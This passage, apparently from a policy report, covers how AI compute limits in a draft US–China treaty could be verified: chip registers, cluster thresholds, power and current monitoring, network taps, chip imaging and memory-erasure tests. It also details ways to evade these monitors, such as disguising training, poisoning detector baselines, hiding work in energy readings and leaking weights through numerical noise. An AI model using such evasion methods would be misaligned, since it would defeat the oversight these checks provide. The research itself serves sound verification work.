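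The draft defines superintelligence by capability, as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that, so the parties would presume that anyone who develops AI above certain limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. START's counting rule for warheads similarly spared the parties from establishing what each missile actually carried.

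The draft bans training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or training an existing one further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit for a new model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but they limit compute because they need a test that can be applied before training.

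An inspector can't see how many operations a training run has used, so the draft also limits hardware. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, which is a total processing performance of 15,824. A "covered chip cluster" is a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them to work on a task together. Covered chip clusters must be in declared facilities that inspectors monitor, but smaller sets can stay where they are.

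The memory limit makes it harder for an owner to divide a forbidden training run among many small groups of chips. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Ten H200s count as only ten H100-equivalents by speed, but the draft covers them because they have 1,410 gigabytes of memory. The threshold for link speed is higher than the speed of an ordinary internet connection, so scattered home computers would not normally count as one cluster.

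Measuring total capacity also avoids much of the argument over what an AI chip is. The draft defines AI chips partly by purpose, as circuits designed mainly for AI, but its definition may also include other hardware that works well for AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates the two groups and rely on the cluster's total capacity instead. A drone containing NXP's i.MX 8M Plus would be hard to classify because the chip has a small neural-network unit, but an owner would need more than ten thousand of these units to reach the capacity limit.

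The number 16 links the hardware limit to the training limit. Sixteen H100s, each running at 40 per cent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, perform

16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second,

and need 10²⁴ / (6.4 × 10¹⁵) = 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years, to reach the ban. Scher and colleagues get a shorter time, two years, because they assume 50 per cent use and 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast. On either estimate, the owner of an uncovered group could hardly break the ban in a useful time. The same 16 chips could reach 10²² FLOP within one to three weeks, however, so the hardware limit would not stop an owner from training medium-sized models without approval. As training becomes more efficient, 16 chips will also achieve more, so the draft restricts research on better training methods and lets a technical body lower the limits.

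### Counting and moving the chips

Under the draft, each government would have 120 days to find the covered clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and the links between them. The government would update it at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, with the same owners. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger building and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

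The inspectors' first job would be to count the chips in data centres and make sure that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors using site visits and cameras for this, which would require no new technology. Under the 2025 draft, an owner who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer.

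An empty rack is weak evidence that computing capacity has been eliminated, because the chips that were in it will work equally well in another building. The draft therefore counts broken, surplus and retired chips as working ones until inspectors have overseen their destruction, and it generally forbids owners to salvage parts from them. This rule means inspectors don't have to test whether a chip is broken, and it prevents owners from writing off good chips as defective and selling them.

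Inspectors would also need to track new chips from the factory. This is more feasible than with most technologies because few companies can make the parts. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

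If inspectors could not reliably monitor how an owner used a group of chips, the draft would require the owner to switch them off. A power meter can confirm that chips are off much more easily than it can show what they are computing. But the owner can switch them back on in minutes, so inspectors would have to keep watching the chips.

### Slowing the links between groups

Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange adjustments to its weights, which is why the American export rule of 2022 measured link speed. Groups of chips that each run a separate copy of a finished model need to exchange very little, since they receive questions and send back text. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting perhaps 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. They think owners could do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and that inspectors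 could check the cables without reading any code.

Training a model across several groups of chips requires much more traffic than serving customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a busy chip produces about 2,000 tokens per second and that each token takes about 200 bytes to send to a customer. At that rate, 128 chips need a link of about 50 megabytes per second. If several such groups trained a model with 70 billion weights and shared a two-byte adjustment for every weight after each step, each group would have to send about 140 gigabytes per step. This would take around 46 minutes over the same link, so sending the data for a run of 20,000 steps would take more than a year and a half.

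But 128 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation could train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP on their own in about seven and a half months. Slow links are therefore better at preventing very large training runs than at enforcing a limit as low as MIRI's, which would require smaller groups or additional checks. Developers are also finding ways to train models while exchanging data less often, which makes slow links less effective. For this reason the 2025 draft would restrict research on distributed training, though governments would have to enforce that restriction on people and publications rather than on hardware.

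### Accounting for the work

Inspectors who know how many chips a data centre has can ask its operator to account for the time they were running. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits in which a cloud company calculates each customer's use from its allocation and billing records:

compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

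A customer could divide a large job among several cloud companies, so the companies would have to share information. The audits would mostly use existing records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network use for commercial reasons.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in the 90 days between two updates of the register. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations is 3.2 per cent of that total, so inspectors would have to account for almost all of the centre's activity to rule one out. If the operator reported 38 per cent utilisation instead of 40, the difference would be enough to hide the run. Utilisation is also the hardest number in the formula to check, because it depends on the program as well as the chips.

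Inspectors could check some of the operator's claims by rerunning samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and comparing the results. They could also measure physical signals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers using measures such as power and network traffic have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But these classifiers were trained on records from an MIT computing centre, where users presumably had little reason to disguise their jobs. Scher and Thiergart expected this kind of classification to be difficult if a government was trying to cheat.

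In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether a program could detect disguised training from the electric current to an AI chip, measured for 23.4 hours with a coil around the cable. The program was given only examples of permitted work, in this test inference and idling, and flagged anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. When Kimpson left idling out of the examples, the program raised an alarm 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. An operator who supplied incomplete examples would therefore cause constant alarms, but corrupted examples could undermine the method.

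This laboratory result is encouraging for slow, cheap monitoring of declared chips, and it weakens the 2024 view that such signals would probably fail if the activity were disguised. But a data centre has thousands of chips and often changes its software, and each new permitted program may look unfamiliar until the detector has been trained on it. Inspectors would need to know how often this caused false alarms before accusing anyone.

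### Six approaches and what they still need

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers agreements about work that takes thousands of chips for several months. It divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work produced the models and outputs the operator says it did, check that those models follow the rules, account for all use of known data centres, and make sure that nobody is hiding others. The paper describes six ways of obtaining the evidence.

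| Approach | How it would work | What exists | What is missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records its own activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common in AI chips | Designs that a rival government can trust; older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Commercial taps and recorders | Analysis that can confirm a cluster ran only the declared work |
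| Physical sensors | Power and similar measurements show whether declared work adds up to the total | Sensors and early experiments | Good predictions of how much power each job uses; tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Precedents in other fields | Protection from the state; depends on how many staff are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions between accounts | Precedents in other fields | A reliable way to recognise a rehearsed lie |
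| National intelligence | Governments use their own sources | Intelligence agencies | Evidence that other governments can check |

Baker and colleagues describe the approaches as largely independent, and think that each could verify compliance by itself if governments developed it fully. If that is right, a violator would have to defeat all of them at once. But some would probably fail together. A government that frightens its engineers out of whistleblowing can also coach them for interviews. Network taps and physical sensors may both require small trusted computer clusters to analyse their data, so a flaw in those clusters could affect both.

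Governments could fairly soon use the three approaches that rely on people. The technical approaches would probably be possible to evade until engineers made substantial progress. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but many of those answers are designs that nobody has built or attacked. Based on an earlier estimate, Scher and colleagues expect good protection inside chips to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they want inspectors to have continuous physical access.

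Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) relies more heavily on the chips. It proposes hardware that would report its computation directly to an international agency, which could lower the limit as training became more efficient. Such chips would reduce the number of inspections, but both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with them during manufacture. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper for MIRI, considers such trust almost impossible between rivals. Researchers have shown that a factory can plant a fault in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without altering the layout visible under a microscope.

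### Committing to evidence and opening it later

Cankaya proposes monitoring the cables instead. The operator would keep its data, but would have to give inspectors a fixed record of it before knowing which parts they would ask to examine.

A glass splitter on each cable leaving a group of chips sends a copy of the light to a simple recording device. The device calculates hashes, the short strings that Mittelsteadt proposed for checking a weapon's code, from the traffic and sends only these to the inspectors. The operator keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce it exactly, and a list identifying each piece.

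Weeks or months later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching data into a sealed computer room inside its own data centre, where separate computers trusted by each side rerun the declared work. If the results match the record, the computers check whether the work was allowed, for example whether it used an approved model. They release a short verdict only if they agree on it. The operator fails the check if it can't produce the data or if the data's hash doesn't match. If the recalculated result is different, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, and the inspectors have to investigate.

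Random choice keeps the amount of checking low. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, the probability of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 3,000 checks, inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching an operator who has falsified one record in a thousand, whether the operator has a million records or a trillion. But the same forbidden run makes up a smaller share of a larger operator's work. In the data centre with 10,000 chips, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP was about 3.2 per cent of 90 days' computation, and 100 checks would probably find it if the false records made up a similar share. A country with a million such chips could carry out the same run with about 0.03 per cent of its computation. Inspectors would have only a 62 per cent chance of finding it with 3,000 checks, and would need about 10,000 to raise the chance to 96 per cent.

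Cankaya argues that these odds can deter a government that wants to keep its cheating secret, because a single failed check may expose it. For this to work, the two sides must agree on how to tell cheating from a fault. Otherwise, a government could blame every mismatch on a faulty cable, which would weaken the deterrent, or inspectors could treat every fault as a violation, which could end the agreement within its first month.

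Traffic records also don't cover work that sends no data out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues explain that a tap at the edge of a data centre makes it harder to get the results of forbidden work out, but does not stop the work. Inspectors would still have to account for the chips' time, block radio signals and other routes around the taps, and make sure no one carried a disk out of the building.

The largest remaining gap in the design is that the same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs. Inspectors therefore have to allow small, harmless differences in a model's answers, and an operator could use these to hide information. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough in the worst case to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The gap would largely disappear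 if inspectors could reproduce every calculation exactly. Cankaya believes this is possible if operators record details such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together, but the program that demonstrated it was a slow prototype.

Many of the components already exist. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 commercial devices to copy and time its network traffic, and researchers have built a fast switch that removes hidden signals from traffic. Nobody has assembled and tested the complete system. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of the tap in a few months. Securing a real data centre would require more, including better power-line filters and enclosures that can be mass-produced.

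Zero-knowledge proofs might one day replace the sealed room. These mathematical proofs let an operator show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private data. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens. At that speed, one chip would take four weeks to produce 3,000 proofs, which is affordable, but leading models are much larger. The proofs also do not yet reproduce the rounding errors of AI chips exactly.

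### Chips that nobody declared

The most serious objection to the proposals is that taps and meters in declared buildings cannot detect chips in undeclared ones. A government that intended to break the agreement could leave some of its chips off the register. The table shows how long different numbers of H100s would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent use, and how hard Scher and colleagues think the chips would be to find.

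| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably still easy |
| 1,000 | 1 month | Unclear |
| 100 | 9 to 10 months | May be quite difficult below this number |
| 16 | 5 years | Allowed without declaration |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could thus break the ban in a month, and nobody knows whether intelligence agencies would notice it. Even for larger sites, the evidence that outsiders can detect them is thin. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, also uses 10,000 H100-equivalents as a scale at which outsiders can detect a data centre, but notes that the number comes from a single public analysis and that researchers have studied deliberate concealment too little.

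Supporters of chip tracking reply that inspectors can compare factory output with sales records and registers, then ask where any missing chips went, so they need not rely on finding buildings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on research, including a group for finding secret projects. Tracking would work best for chips made after an agreement began, because those sold earlier are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to suspect the other of hiding some of these older chips. The problem should shrink over time, since AI chips are typically useful for only a few years and a government could not easily replace hidden ones.

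The low training limit also provides some of the margin that Nitze's standard requires, because a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be well behind the leading models of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 80 years on 1,000 hidden H100s and less than ten months on 100,000, but a site with 100,000 would be hard to hide. The margin will shrink if training becomes more efficient, and a government that had secretly copied an advanced model before the agreement would not need to train one.

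### Protecting the operator's secrets

Companies and governments have good reasons to keep inspectors away from their data centres. A thief who copied the weights of a leading model would obtain the result of an expensive training run, and some clusters process military data or private conversations. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could slow innovation and concentrate information and power in the bodies that carry it out.

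Cankaya's design keeps private data in the building and gives inspectors only hashes and short verdicts. The operator sees a copy of everything that leaves, so it can check that the inspectors' equipment sends out nothing else. But the sealed room has to process weights and customer data on computers that the inspectors partly control, and Cankaya thinks leaking even a few bits could be serious. The room might hold only three racks of equipment, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre, but each additional room would be another place where data could leak.

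How much inspectors need to see depends on the rule. To verify a limit on training, they may need only chip counts, power measurements and some repeated calculations. Cankaya also wants the system to enforce rules on how people use models, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. Inspectors cannot check such a rule by measuring computation, so they or their software have to examine the content. Scher and colleagues also find it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous. An agreement that limited only training would therefore require less intrusive inspections, but it would have to begin before existing models became too dangerous to use freely.

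For military and intelligence sites, the 2025 draft allows foreign inspectors less access and relies more on automated monitoring. This may be the only way to persuade governments to include those sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other governments might consider the arrangement unfair, and a government planning a violation would have a reason to call its data centres sensitive.

### When one safeguard weakens another

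The 2026 designs also show that a solution to one verification problem can make another worse. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues give a small example from internet traffic. Some numbers in a message's header are random, and an operator could use them to hide information. A fixed formula for choosing the numbers would prevent this, but it would also make them predictable, which would help attackers take over connections. They propose that both sides commit to random values in advance and then combine them, so that neither side controls the result.

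Protecting the operator's secrets creates a similar difficulty. The operator has to pass the inspectors' signals through its own equipment to remove anything hidden in their timing, but that equipment could also alter the signals. Cankaya would use another glass splitter to send a copy of the output back to the inspectors' device, which can then compare it with what it sent. These solutions seem reasonable, though each adds equipment that somebody has to install, inspect and guard. Chips that an international body could switch off remotely would help to stop a violation, but anyone who gained control of the switch could disable a country's AI systems. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

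Better monitoring of declared data centres could push violations elsewhere, which is harder to prevent. Scher and Thiergart expect that if an agreement banned large training runs, a government that wanted to cheat would spread the work over many smaller sites. An agreement could require inspectors to monitor smaller sites too, but they would then have more sites to visit and more secrets to protect. Cankaya's splitters and sealed rooms only work in buildings that inspectors already know about. To detect violations in other buildings, governments would have to rely on chip records, intelligence and people willing to report what they have seen.

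## Laboratory tests of whether hardware or stored data is present

Researchers have tested several techniques that inspectors would need under these proposals. They have opened chips to compare them with their designs, identified a processor's workload from the current it draws, and devised ways to prove that a device has erased its memory. The techniques differ in whether they can support a claim of absence, inability or lasting inability.

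### Opening a chip and comparing it with its design

A chip does its logic in standard cells, small groups of transistors that each carry out one simple operation. The cells lie in rows beneath the layers of wiring, and the designer fills the gaps between cells with filler cells that do nothing. An inspector who has the design file knows which cell should be in each position.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether a microscope could reveal where a chip differs from its design. They used four chips, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing generations, with 3.4 million cells in total. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, nobody could alter the finished chips, so Moos, who had designed them, changed ten cells in each design file. His colleagues then had to find the 40 differences without knowing where they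 were.

The researchers milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until they reached the cells, then took several thousand pictures with an electron microscope. Software joined the pictures, lined them up with the design and cropped out an image of each cell. Where the design showed a filler cell, a program checked for the tiny vertical connections that only working cells have. It compared each of the remaining cells with a reference picture of a cell of the same type.

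| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and wrongly flagged 517 cells, about one in 6,600. Despite this low error rate, most flagged cells were false positives because so few cells had changed. On the 28-nanometre chip, only 7 of the 367 flagged cells were real changes. Dust and debris affected 161 cells across the four chips, so a clean room would help.

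These chips were tiny, yet the team needed 36 hours to image just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. At that pace, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image an 814-square-millimetre chip such as Nvidia's H100, which also has much smaller features. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the work among many microscopes, or imaging only the part that matters, such as a security module. To examine every layer quickly, inspectors could strip several copies of the same chip to different depths, though a modern chip can have up to 100 layers.

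Imaging also destroys the chip, so inspectors would have to judge a batch from a random sample. If 1 per cent of the chips in a large batch contained a forbidden circuit, inspectors would have to destroy about 300 chips for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that did.

Checking most component-based definitions would be easier than finding single altered cells. An inspector checking for a neural-network unit would look for a large block of cells, and Puschner and colleagues found every added cell even on the newest chip they examined. Disabled circuits, such as those in Nvidia's H20, are harder to check because they would still appear in the pictures.

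Faults planted by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon are harder still to find. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) considers them detectable in theory but extremely difficult to find in large modern designs. It cites an estimate that good pictures of the contact layer, which joins the transistors to the wiring, cost 16 times as much as pictures of a metal layer. Engineers can measure a working chip's power use or emissions without destroying it, but this usually reveals only changes larger than about a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design. A single changed cell in the 28-nanometre chip made up less than a millionth of its design.

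Nobody can add circuits to a finished chip, so imaging that shows a circuit is absent can also support a claim that the chip will never be able to perform a given function, provided that the function needs the circuit and no other part of the chip can do the same work. The conclusion applies to the rest of the batch only as far as the sample represents it, and the owner may still be able to add a second chip to the machine.

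### Identifying a processor's work from its current

Measurements of a processor's emissions and power use show what it is doing, so they can help inspectors when the hardware is lawful. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip training and running 17 language models and performing 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

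The program recognised training mainly by its periodic updates to the weights. These updates depend more on memory than on arithmetic, so they cause a distinctive dip in the current. The useful signal was at fairly low frequencies, and the program worked nearly as well with 256 times fewer measurements per second. Inspectors may therefore not need expensive recorders, but they need access to the cables and probably a continuous presence at the site.

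Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings in which they disguised training as inference in four ways. The program detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of the disguises, although it had been given no examples of the disguise being tested. Under the fourth, it detected between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model, and at least 98 per cent after they added a rule aimed at the weight update. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

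Kimpson tested his detector, which learns only from permitted work, on the same type of chip with the same type of probe. He hid 188 periods of training among periods of inference on a single chip. With continuous monitoring, the detector detected all of them, typically within three seconds. In three other runs, training and inference ran on the chip at the same time, and the detector flagged every five-second stretch. This is good evidence that a second job on the same chip does not necessarily hide training, though he used only one small model.

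The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is too little data to estimate a reliable rate, especially since the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. If the same rate held for each of 10,000 chips, inspectors would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, since the detector was in alarm almost constantly during undeclared work unrelated to AI.

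The recordings of permitted work need as much protection as the probe. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, and the detector then missed one of the disguised training runs completely. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no warning that the recordings were contaminated. He recommends that inspectors watch the recordings being made and later test the detector with training that closely resembles permitted work. They would also need recordings from several days, because a detector set with a short recording from one day flagged 29 per cent of the same permitted inference on other days.

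Cloud companies, which rent chips to many customers at once, could use the chips' built-in sensors instead of probes. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work as training. It caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several chips, but only 43 to 87 per cent under the hardest disguises that were not in the data used to build it.

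This method costs almost nothing to run and does not expose customers' models or data to the company. But if the program judged 10,000 chips separately every 30 seconds, a 3 per cent error rate would produce about 300 false alarms each time, so the company would have to combine evidence over longer periods. The method is also better suited to monitoring customers than governments, because a customer normally cannot change the sensor readings, whereas a government that controls the machine could forge them unless the chips had tamper-resistant sensors.

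### One meter for a whole building

One meter on a building's power supply would be much easier for inspectors to install than a probe on every chip. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate and then all exchange results, roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. From five minutes of readings, the program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without a large training run. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

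Kimpson and colleagues set the detection program to raise a false alarm in about one day-long recording in a thousand. At that setting, the most effective disguise escaped detection in 13 per cent of runs over a full day. In a small test, this disguise also required 93 per cent more training data, and so nearly twice the computation, for the same result.

All the power readings came from a simulation. Its model of training used published measurements, but the researchers had to devise their own model of inference and did not check it against a real building. In the main tests, the training run used 90 per cent of the computing power, and a small run among many customers' jobs would probably be harder to find. Ordinary work with a regular cycle can also look like training.

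A government worried about spies might put its computers in a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves and magnetic fields. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) describes how to recover a network's structure from the magnetic signal of the chip running it. *Kraken* (2026) considers an attacker who picks up a chip's radio emissions from farther away and uses them to identify a language model and extract some of its weights. Shielding would make such spying harder, but it would also interfere with any inspection that relied on the same signals, such as one using the emission sensors Mittelsteadt proposed for weapons.

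A power meter can work even if shielding blocks a computer's radio waves, because the computer still needs electricity. But equipment between the chips and the meter might smooth out the changes in power. In the simulation, removing half the signal near the training rhythm made little difference to detection, but removing 90 per cent or more reduced detection to between 45 and 63 per cent in the worst cases. A large battery in the supply might have a similar effect. Inspectors would therefore want their meter between the chips and any filter or battery, which might mean putting it inside the enclosure.

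### Why power does not reveal the number of operations

To enforce a limit on training compute, inspectors may also want to know how much computation a chip has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested whether inspectors could infer this from total energy use. On an Nvidia A100, one operation used between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules, depending mostly on the number format, so the same total energy use could correspond to very different amounts of computation.

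Suppose the owner declares 16-bit work that uses a share h of the chip's capacity. The energy per declared operation can range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The owner can run the cheap kind, let inspectors assume the expensive kind, and spend the difference on hidden 8-bit operations that cost as little as 0.51 picojoules each. With an allowance for uncertainty about the chip's idle power, the energy readings cannot rule out hidden work equal to

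2.14h + 0.26

times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The hidden work also has to fit into the chip's spare time. Since 8-bit operations run twice as fast, this gives a second limit of

2 × (1 − h).

The owner can hide the most work when the two limits are equal, at h = 0.42, where both are about 1.16. The meter cannot rule out that hidden work filled all the spare time.

This is a worst case, because the owner might not be able to meet all these conditions at once, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that would hide at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity. If inspectors could impose the most favourable restrictions on the owner and rerun the declared work under known conditions, they could lower the limit sharply, to 0.059. If the same fraction applied to 10,000 H100s, it would still allow about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations at full speed in 90 days, which is above the 10²⁴ at which the ban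 in MIRI's draft treaty starts.

At best, current and power monitoring can therefore show that a machine did not train a model while inspectors were monitoring it. It cannot show that a component is absent or that the machine is unable to train a model. Kimpson's detector can keep working for as long as its probe stays in place, so it could help with sustained verification, but the owner still has a chip that can start training at any time.

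### Filling a memory with random data

An inspector who asks a device to list its files has to trust the software that produces the list. In 2010 Perito and Tsudik introduced a method that avoids this. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) describes it as the earliest software-based method of its kind. The inspector's computer sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold, and in the simplest version, the device must send all the data back. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) requires that at some point in a successful test, the data fill the device's whole writable memory and match the inspector's copy.

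Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that stores 80 GB of it in an 80 GB memory has no room for anything else. The inspector must finish sending the data before asking for any of it back. Otherwise the device could return each piece as it arrived and leave its old files untouched.

Checking random places is quicker than checking the whole memory. If the device has hidden 1 GB of old data, it must have dropped 1/80 of the test data. The inspector asks for small blocks from places chosen at random after the transfer. The device answers each request correctly with probability 79/80, so it passes 400 checks with probability

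(79/80)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 per cent.

The blocks have to be long enough that the device can't guess them. If the inspector asked for single bits, the device could guess half the missing ones correctly, and its chance of passing would rise to about 8 per cent. Detecting smaller hidden files also requires more checks.

| Hidden data | Chance of passing 400 checks | Checks needed to reduce the chance below 1 per cent |
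|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | Practically zero | 35 |
| 1 GB | 0.7 per cent | 367 |
| 100 MB | 61 per cent | 3,682 |
| 10 MB | 95 per cent | 36,840 |

A drone's object-recognition network may take up only 10 MB, but a computer could do even 40,000 checks quickly. Sending the random data takes longer. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can fill 80 GB in about a minute, but would need more than nine days to fill a data centre's petabyte of storage. Later researchers shortened the message by sending a small random value and having the device calculate the rest of the data from it. Their security proofs rely on an idealised assumption about the functions used.

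### Hidden memory and outside help

Inspectors also have to know how much memory the device has. This is difficult with flash storage, which is used in phones, drones and most modern servers. A flash drive has more memory than it reports, so that it can replace worn parts, and old data can remain in areas that ordinary software cannot reach. A drive that reports one terabyte may have another 70 GB in reserve, enough for a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) calls reading every physical block the most reliable check, but far too slow and expensive for normal use.

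A device can also pass the test with outside help. If another computer stores the random data and answers the inspector's questions, the device can keep all its old files. Most versions of the method therefore require inspectors to isolate the device during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three versions that remain secure even if the device can contact a helper, provided that contact is slow. Inspectors can then time each answer to tell whether the device is getting help. A signal takes about 10 microseconds to travel through fibre to a building one kilometre away and back, while a chip can read its own working memory in about a tenth of a microsecond. A helper in the same rack would be much harder to detect by timing.

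If these conditions hold, the test gives strong evidence that a file is absent from the device, without requiring inspectors to trust the device's software. At that moment, the device also cannot run a model, because its writable memory contains only random data. But the test also erases everything the owner is allowed to keep, so the owner has to reload the permitted software afterwards and could reload the forbidden file too. Reloading a 70 GB model over the same 10-gigabit connection would take about a minute.

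## Deleting a model or removing one ability from it

Filling a machine's memory with random data can show that a model is gone from that machine, but an order to delete a model covers every copy. Another order might let the owner keep the model but require the removal of one ability, such as knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. There is no separate file to erase for that ability, because it depends on weights that other abilities also depend on.

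### What Everalbum had to delete

Everalbum ran an app called Ever that stored people's photos. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had switched on face recognition for most users without letting them turn it off. It also alleged that Everalbum had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The company settled in 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations.

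The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to destroy the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts. The company had 90 days to destroy the "face embeddings" (lists of numbers that describe a face) of everyone who had not agreed to their creation, and "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the biometric information of Ever's users.

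This definition resembles a resource threshold. As with the American export rule on model weights, someone with only the file would probably need the company's training records to tell whether the order covered it. The settlement with Clearview AI, by contrast, restricted a database of faces and let the company keep selling its algorithm. Earlier FTC orders had also let companies keep algorithms built on data they had to delete, according to the law firm Weil's note *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021). Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, compared the new remedy to making a company give up money earned by deceiving customers.

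Everalbum had to confirm each deletion to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that another law required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit, but it had to describe the material and name the law. Within 30 days after that duty ended, it had to swear that the material was gone. Everalbum also had to submit a sworn compliance report after a year, and MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reported that the FTC would make it public. The FTC could also demand records with ten days' notice, interview staff who agreed to talk, and send investigators posing as customers. The order did not require an outside technician to search the company's computers.

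### Copies that nobody has found

A sworn statement gives the signer a strong reason to be honest and lets the authorities punish a lie if they discover it. But the signer can only swear to the copies they know about, and a model in commercial use may be on hundreds of servers, in backups and on an engineer's laptop. Developers also save versions of a model during training, and anyone who has a late one can finish the training cheaply. The deletion clause in Everalbum's order does not mention any copies that customers might already have had.

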